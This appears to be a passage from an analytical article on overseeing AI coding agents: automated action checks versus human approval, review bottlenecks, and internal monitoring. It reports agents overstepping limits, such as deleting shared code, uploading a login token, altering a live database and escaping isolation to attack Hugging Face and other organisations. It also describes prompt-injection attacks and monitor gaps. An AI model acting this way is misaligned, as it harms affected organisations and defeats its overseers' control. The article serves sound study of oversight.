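However, the testers were paid to work on a practice project, so they had little to lose. A developer who could wipe out her own company's database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also designed the study, sells the product, and benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer.

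Its evidence from real sessions comes only from those that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm. Because the figures exclude unflagged sessions, they also can't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

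### What the automated check misses

The check did less well on real mistakes than on the commands in the experiment. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so an agent that takes 1,000 harmless steps would be blocked about four times, which is far less trouble than hundreds of permission requests.

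Anthropic says the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When it made the check the default in August, it still advised users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

Willison, an independent developer, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, but he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the check let through in the experiment. He worries more about *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read and obey. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 such attacks against each of three Claude models succeeded with the check switched on.

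That result is less informative about the check than it seems. Without the check or any other added safeguard, Anthropic's latest models gave in to only 0.09% of the attacks on average, or about two in 2,160, so there was almost nothing left for the check to stop. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and an attacker could use one that wasn't tested.

### Reviewing the result instead of the steps

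A person who doesn't approve each step can still review the finished work. Programmers have long done this through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to shared code. A colleague usually reads the changes before they are added.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that increase reflects changes across the whole company, and the study's main estimate is that AI use was associated with a 1.46-fold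 increase in output.

Human review didn't keep pace. The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

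For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. It looks as if each reviewer could write only a limited number of careful reviews a month, and the rest of the extra pull requests went to software or were approved without comment.

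The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality was unaffected, since a count of reversals misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or some defects may not have been found yet. The company was also already keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so an ordinary firm might have more difficulty.

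Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent writes it ten times as fast, the job takes 1.4 hours instead of five, and review takes up more than two-thirds of the time instead of a fifth. Making the agent faster still would save at most another 24 minutes. Any further savings have to come from the time spent on review, which makes it tempting to review less.

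### How much work the laboratories have handed over

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first results of an index it plans to update regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

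In the index, AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervises. This is level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and more than 90% of the work was at this level or above. Anthropic says that none of the work it measured was at level 5.

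People can't approve each step that AI agents take at the scale Anthropic runs them. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its main internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would have required more than 17,000 people working full-time.

Instead, software screens every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system looks for problems afterwards. It sends roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week to another automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Mint doesn't report how many harmful actions both systems missed. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the software misses many harmful actions.

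Anthropic produced these figures itself. It built the index from internal messages and other records, and it notes that its own models made the ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought Anthropic's earlier staff survey on the same trend was little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Work records are probably better evidence than a survey, but outsiders can't check the ratings without seeing the records. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which might help.

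OpenAI has a programme to automate research. It says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human help. It also says it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable.

### When agents went beyond their limits

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent tries to do the job but goes further than its user wanted.

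The incidents of summer 2026 were far more serious. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, which was too late for a human on the loop to stop it.

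Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and mentioned the pause in the same September post that described its progress in automating research.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. It halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests didn't reliably stay within the scope its testers had authorised.

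OpenAI plans to publish regular reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and released the first six in mid-September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The break-ins happened during tests in which people had asked the agents to attack something, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent that fixes bugs will do something it shouldn't. But in each case the company was wrong about what its agents could reach. Asking a person to approve every command might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, if that person had understood the commands. With 1,200 agents running, though, the person would probably have approved commands much as the paid testers did.

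### Do agents meet the conditions for removing an operator?

Most agents don't meet the conditions that allow a metro to run without a driver. The clearest gap is that they lack a bounded domain like the train's track. An agent with a company's passwords and an internet connection can reach whatever those passwords open, and its user may not know how much that is.

Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that stops just before sending an email does no damage, but one that stops halfway through moving customers' records to a new database may leave them split between the old database and the new one, and the website may not work with either. Claude Code hands control back to the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Handing back control is a sensible minimal risk condition for the email but perhaps not for the database.

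Test results also go out of date quickly. The Trajectory Labs study compared Claude Code with Codex, a rival agent from OpenAI, using the versions available on 17 July. Anthropic published the results three weeks later. By then OpenAI had released a new version of its automated check, and Anthropic warned that this could change the comparison. Even if the software stayed the same, each customer gives it different files, passwords and instructions, so tests at a bank are only a limited guide to how an agent will behave at a hospital.

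In one respect, though, agents are easier to make safe than taxis, because their users can isolate them from anything they might damage. Suppose a developer gives an agent a copy of her company's code on a separate machine with no passwords and no internet connection, and asks it to fix a bug. The agent can delete every file there or stop at any moment without doing harm. When it finishes, she can run the tests, read the changes, and throw the copy away if she doesn't like them. She seems to have no good reason to approve each command.

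Anthropic reports that agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, run research experiments overnight and have finished pull requests ready for review by morning. The engineers then have to read them all, and judging by He and colleagues' figures, that review may change as the number of pull requests grows.

Isolating an agent makes it harder to use, because many tasks need the internet or a live system, and somebody has to set up access for each one. Some mistakes also can't be undone. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website instead, and the automated check stopped it. The company could have restored a deleted report from a backup, but it couldn't have undone the disclosure once outsiders had read the report.

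### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as users give an agent more control. They accept some agents but oppose "fully autonomous" ones, which can write and run their own code without limits that people have set in advance. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months after the paper came out.

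One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American military computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with other warning systems and found it was wrong. This is a good argument for keeping a person involved who has independent information and time to use it. A developer who sees only one line of code and an approval button has neither, so the example supports human judgement in grave decisions much better than it supports approval of each step.

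Anthropic opposes requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It thinks such a rule would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it would naturally prefer this approach, but its experiment supports the narrower claim that routine approval catches very little.

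The two positions are closer than they look. An agent that runs behind an automated check, in an area its user has chosen, works within limits that people set beforehand, so it isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. They could accept that it is safer than an agent whose tired user approves everything. Their argument is still a reason not to give agents more freedom just because the check has worked so far. If the limits fail, as they did in July, the agent may be as free as a fully autonomous one, though nobody decided to allow it.

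People who favour automated checks usually want to save human attention for actions that are grave or impossible to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for developers appear to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need approval for about eight. Approving all 1,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, while reviewing the eight carefully at three minutes each would take 24 minutes. But Claude made these estimates from limited information. Also, as with the ferry's referral rule, if the software wrongly labels an action reversible, the human operator will never see it.

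Fewer approval requests won't be enough. The paid testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had time to get tired. The person who approves the eight actions also needs to know what each one would do and whom it would affect. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked about the work as a whole and have an opinion on the answer.

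Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who uses the automated check for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions open at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he checks its work himself before it goes out. This is a customer's story on a vendor's website, but his rule is a good one because it depends on who would suffer from a mistake. A developer can reasonably risk an afternoon of her own work to avoid clicking "approve" all day, but she can't accept that risk on behalf of the customers whose records are in the database.
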